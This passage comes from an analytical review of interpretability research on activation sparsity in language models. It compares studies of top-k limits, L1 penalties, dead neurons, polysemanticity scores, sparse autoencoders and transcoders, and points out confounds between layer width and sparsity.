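Harsher pruning shows that small activations do matter when added together. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The error in the pruned layer's output was then larger than the output's variance, and the model's predictions changed substantially. Adding a trained linear map after the pruned layer reversed most of the change in predictions, although the error in the layer's output remained large. So the small activations account for much of the layer's output, but a fixed correction can replace much of their effect on next-token predictions.

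Reviving dead neurons in the models of Cetin and colleagues barely changed cross-entropy, which went from 2.297 to 2.298. If 30 per cent of a layer's neurons are dead, reviving them increases the number of live neurons by about 43 per cent. In a layer crowded with features, the extra neurons should reduce interference and lower the loss. The result therefore suggests that the layer was not short of neurons, but the evidence is weak because it comes from single training runs, and a neuron that fires again has not necessarily learned anything useful.

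The number of active neurons does not determine whether a layer has more features than neurons either. Suppose that each feature uses ten neurons and that active features rarely share them. Then 29 active neurons represent about 2.9 active features, which implies about 2,900 features in total if each is active on one token in a thousand, or 29,000 if each is active on one in ten thousand. A layer with fewer than 4,000 live neurons would have fewer features than neurons in the first case and at least seven features per neuron in the second.

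The small increase in loss therefore makes it unlikely that the penalty removed many common and useful features. It does not rule out that superposition survived, that rare features disappeared, or that there was little superposition to remove.

### Separating width from sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues examined what individual neurons respond to. They trained a five-layer Sparse Transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The model's residual stream has 256 dimensions, and each MLP layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons. A top-k limit keeps only the eight most active neurons in each layer, so about 0.1 per cent fire on any token.

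Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 neurons at random and gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron, then used only that description to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 other passages, half of which activated it. The automated interpretability score is the average accuracy of these predictions.

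| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 0.500 | – |
| Smallest dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The model that scores 0.565 has one neuron for every 32 in the Sparse Transformer, so comparing them mixes the effects of width and sparsity. The dense model with the same loss as the Sparse Transformer is also narrower, by a factor of eight. Widening it to 8,192 neurons raises the score by 0.062, and adding the top-k limit raises it by another 0.199. By this estimate, sparsity accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The intervals for the two dense models overlap, so the gain from width alone could be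 due to chance.

The top-k limit may work well because the layer is so wide, so it might not help as much in a narrow layer. Checking this would require a score for a model with 1,024 neurons and a limit of eight. Korznikov and colleagues trained one, among 35 models with seven widths and five settings of the limit, but they report scores only for the four models in the table.

A fitted formula relates loss to the layer's width and to k, the limit on active neurons. Lowering k from 64 to eight raises the predicted loss by about 3 per cent. Making the layer 2.3 times wider cancels the increase but requires more computation.

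The score of 0.866 is evidence against a code in which each neuron responds to many unrelated features. If the descriptions never predict activity in silent passages, this score means they identify about 73 per cent of the active passages, compared with 21 per cent for the dense model with the same loss. A neuron in the pair code responds to 99 features, so a description that covered five of them would identify only about 5 per cent of its active passages and score about 0.53. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises, verbs of planning or the moral at the end of a story.

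Many of these concepts are combinations of a word and its context. One neuron responds to "from" after "tired", one to "listen" when a character fails to listen, and another to "in" when a character notices something nearby. A tight top-k limit favours such neurons, as the coloured shapes showed. But children's stories repeat these phrases so often that a network might learn them without any limit on activity. Comparing these concepts with those in the dense models would help distinguish the two explanations.

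TinyStories may also contain few enough features for 8,192 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues say their model learns mainly surface patterns, characters' states and simple narrative conventions, with no features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge. They reset neurons that almost never fired, and only 3.5 per cent of this model's neurons were dead. When the layer was twice as wide and the limit was the same, 22.9 per cent were dead despite the resets, which could mean that the wider layer had more neurons than it could use.

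Korznikov and colleagues also compressed one of the sparse layers, training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the original 8,192. Its error was 7.8 per cent of the variance. For each original neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the dense layer's activity when that neuron fired. Each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its own activity from about 150 original neurons. One dense neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. Original neurons that often fired together also tended to use the same dense neurons.

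These numbers are consistent with neurons being shared, because 8,192 features that each use 20 of 1,024 neurons average 160 features per neuron. They show that a narrow layer can perform nearly the same computation with mixed neurons. However, the dense layer had both fewer neurons and no limit on activity, so this comparison again cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Clear neurons and poor dictionaries

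The Sparse Transformer can also be used to test dictionary learning. Each active neuron adds a known vector to the residual stream, so the output of an MLP layer is a sum of at most eight vectors from a list of 8,192. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 learned directions and eight active coefficients on these outputs, so it could have learned the true directions.

The learned directions did not match the true vectors. The reconstruction error was only 3.8 per cent of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest learned direction was 0.465. The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24. Several other designs and limits gave similar or worse results, with similarities from 0.365 to 0.469.

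The neurons are easy to describe, but their output vectors must overlap heavily because there are 32 neurons per dimension of the residual stream. If the vectors were random, the largest overlap would be around a third, and Donoho and Elad's guarantee would cover only one or two active vectors instead of eight. Here the penalty acts on MLP neurons, while the dictionary has to work with the residual stream.

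A transcoder, which is a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, did better than the autoencoders, which reconstruct the output from itself. The transcoder's learned output directions had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, and its error was only 1 per cent of the variance. It also did better under all the alternative settings. The layer's input evidently contains information about which neurons fire that is hard to recover from the output alone. Korznikov and colleagues did not train autoencoders on comparable dense models, so the experiment does not show whether the top-k limit made dictionary learning easier or harder.

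They also looked for small groups of neurons that could produce a given prediction alone. In one story, Jack is hungry and looks for "something to", and the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98 per cent. With every MLP neuron outside a group of 11 set to zero, the model still gave "eat" at least 95 per cent of its original probability. Across 16 such prompts, 15 needed no more than 50 neurons to reach this level, and the median was 12. For every prompt, the full model gave one answer a probability of at least 80 per cent.

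Models trained without sparse activations can also have small circuits of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe earlier work in which circuits of ordinary neurons were, in some settings, as small and accurate as circuits of learned features. The neurons in such a circuit can still respond to unrelated things on other inputs.

### A top-k limit on the residual stream

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, limited each layer's hidden state rather than its MLP neurons. They kept only the 64 largest coordinates of the hidden state in every layer except the last two. This gives the residual stream special axes, which it would not otherwise have. They trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text and introduced the limit gradually over the first fifth of training.

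The limit appears to have materially worsened the largest models, which have 24 layers and 2,048 dimensions, although Takahashi and colleagues conclude that it "does not materially degrade language-model performance". Perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, an increase of 0.22 in cross-entropy. Accuracy fell from 64 to 33 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, and from 37 to 28 per cent on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage. Other tests changed less, and one improved slightly. An ordinary model with half the width had a perplexity of 11.76, almost the same as the limited model's, but scored 56 per cent on ARC-Easy.

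This loss in accuracy would make sense if the residual stream had to carry many more features than it has coordinates. Takahashi and colleagues widened some models, but only to 2,048 coordinates, compared with 8,192 neurons per layer in a Sparse Transformer trained on much simpler text. The limited model also had to learn with most of its residual stream set to zero, so the loss may have other causes.

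Takahashi and colleagues measured how specialised the coordinates were by calculating each one's token entropy, which is higher when its activity is spread more widely over the vocabulary. Token entropy was between 6 and 7 in the limited layers, compared with about 9.4 in the early layers of an ordinary model and between 8 and 9 near its output. If the logarithms are natural, values of 6.5 and 9.4 correspond to activity spread evenly over about 700 and 12,000 tokens. The coordinates clearly became more selective, but a selective coordinate can still have several meanings. For example, a neuron that responded equally to ten unrelated words would have an entropy of only 2.3.

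They also calculated a semantic entropy, which fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. For each coordinate, they selected the tokens with the highest average activation, computed the similarity between every pair and measured how spread out the similarities were. Ten equally unrelated words would have a low semantic entropy because their similarities would be close together. Having fewer tokens also lowers the maximum possible score. Five tokens form only ten pairs, so their entropy cannot exceed 3.3 however unrelated they are. A limit that makes coordinates respond to fewer tokens can therefore improve both measures without separating meanings.

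Interventions provide some support. Increasing a coordinate that responds to the word "work" produced a story about a power plant and a demanding project, and increasing another produced one about scientists. These are individual examples with hand-chosen labels, and the text about work soon became repetitive. Takahashi and colleagues did not measure how often such interventions succeed or whether they have unrelated effects.

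### Strong and weak activations

Whether a neuron looks monosemantic depends on which of its activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied ordinary models with no sparsity penalty, treating the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron as separate units. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they tested how easily an automated judge could recognise the examples that activated a unit. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from across the whole range. The weaker examples often formed several coherent groups, as one would expect from a neuron that serves several features.

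In an example from Shabalin and Piotrowski, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", but no single neuron in layer 22 represents the colour. Instead, three polysemantic neurons fire together, and the transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons into a clean representation of red. As in the pair code, the combination of neurons identifies the feature. This is only one case, and they treat it as preliminary.

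Half of the passages in the test behind the Sparse Transformer's score came from a neuron's active examples, chosen in proportion to activation strength, so weak activations counted for less in the score. In the published examples, one neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something strange:". At about a tenth of its maximum, it also responds to "that" in "she heard that her older brother" and to "It" in "It was foolish". Weak activations like these could come from other features.

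Testing on strong activations can't explain the whole difference, because the dense model of the same width scored 0.667 on the same test. If strong activations were equally clean in all models, the top-k limit would not have raised the score by 0.199. Repeating the test with examples from the whole activation range would show how much of the gain remains when weak activations count equally.

Even a neuron's strongest activations can fail to identify a rare feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. For 75.6 per cent of the phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons in dense models, the figure was close to zero. Single neurons still carried information about the phrases, although the phrases were not their main meaning. Their activations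 distinguished text with a phrase from text without it with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron's strongest example contained the phrase 20.1 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the argument that models can have more dedicated neurons when additional neurons require little extra computation. However, the comparison is between different models, whose training may differ in many other ways.

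Some learned features may not correspond to anything that the network uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that more than half of the feature activations in the later layers of many transcoders came from features that closely matched a single neuron. When they trained a transcoder twice from different starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of neurons. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 that appeared both times, while the layer had 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. If this holds more widely, some of the superposition that researchers infer from the size of their dictionaries is an artefact of training the dictionaries. It also means that an ordinary network can have useful neurons without an activity penalty, so finding such neurons in a penalised network doesn't show that the penalty produced them.

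### Sparse autoencoders on a limited network

Unlike these studies, the newsletter essay *Training for Interpretability* compares sparse autoencoders trained on versions of the same model with and without limits on neuron activity. Its author trained a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, using the same training settings each time. One set of runs used an L1 penalty, and another kept only the most active 10 or 25 per cent of neurons. To measure polysemanticity, the author sorted inputs into categories of meaning and calculated how widely each neuron's activity spread across them.

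| Change to training | Perplexity, from a baseline of 19.8 | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.001 | about 22.8 | about −5% |
| Top 10 per cent of neurons | about 20.5 | about −30% |
| Penalty on correlated neurons, λ = 0.01 | about 21.3 | about +15% |
| Penalty on polysemanticity itself, λ = 0.001 | about 20.3 | about −20% |

The L1 penalty reduced the share of active neurons from about 85 to 60 per cent but hardly changed polysemanticity. The penalty on correlated neurons cut correlations by about 40 per cent but made individual neurons more polysemantic. The rotated code is similar in that its features do not overlap, but each neuron responds to all of them.

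The top-10-per-cent limit looks much better, but about 35 per cent of the model's neurons never fired on the validation data, which could distort the measure of polysemanticity. The essay does not say how dead neurons were scored, but if they count as having zero spread, they alone would lower the average by about 35 per cent, which is more than the reported reduction.

The author also inspected 20 neurons from each model by hand and judged nine (45 per cent) to be clearly monosemantic in the limited model, compared with five (25 per cent) in the baseline. If the models did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in three.

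When the author trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models, those on the limited model used fewer features per input but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The essay suggests that the limit made the activations sparse without making the underlying features sparse. This is possible, and a top-k limit can hide parts of feature directions. But using fewer features normally increases any autoencoder's error, so the autoencoders may just be at different points on the same trade-off. A difference in activation size could also affect where each one falls.

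The essay gives no figures for either quantity, so readers cannot check whether the limited model would be worse at the same number of active features. Its author trained each model only once, did not test whether the learned features matched known properties of the text, and presents the results as a proof of concept. The results are a reason to take seriously the possibility that dictionary learning becomes harder, but they do not establish it.

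### Costs, widths and a better test

Performance is measured differently across the experiments, so the next table converts perplexities to cross-entropy. Even then, the same increase in cross-entropy does not mean the same thing for web text as for children's stories.

| Model | Share of neurons or coordinates active | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters, L1 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
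| *Training for Interpretability*, L1 | about 60% | about 0.14 |
| *Training for Interpretability*, top 10 per cent | at most 10% | about 0.03 |
| Takahashi and colleagues, 2,048 dimensions, top 64 | at most 3.1% | 0.22 |

The essay concludes that L1 penalties increase loss too much, but Cetin and colleagues achieved far sparser activity with less than a third of the increase in loss. The activation function may partly explain the difference. Cetin and colleagues used ReLU gates, which can switch a neuron off completely. The essay describes its model as similar to GPT-2, which usually uses GELU, a function that makes most activations small but rarely zero. The small reduction in polysemanticity in that model is therefore weak evidence of how polysemantic neurons would be in a ReLU network with 0.5 per cent of them active.

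Width also seems to matter. The clearest neurons come from the model that is widest relative to the complexity of its data, and limiting does the most harm in a residual stream that is much narrower by that measure. The results for two-word phrases are consistent with this. But Korznikov and colleagues scored dense models at three widths and a limited model at only one, so their scores do not show whether a limit works better in a wider layer. The other evidence comes from comparing quite different models.

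Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models, which would allow a more direct test. At each width, four models have different top-k limits and one has no limit, and all were trained on the same data in the same order. Scoring the neurons in every model, including on weak activations, would show whether a limit works without extra width. Training sparse autoencoders on each model's MLP neurons and comparing them at the same L0 would show whether a limit makes dictionary learning easier. The models share one random seed, so separating the effect of the limit from chance would require retraining at least some of them with different seeds.
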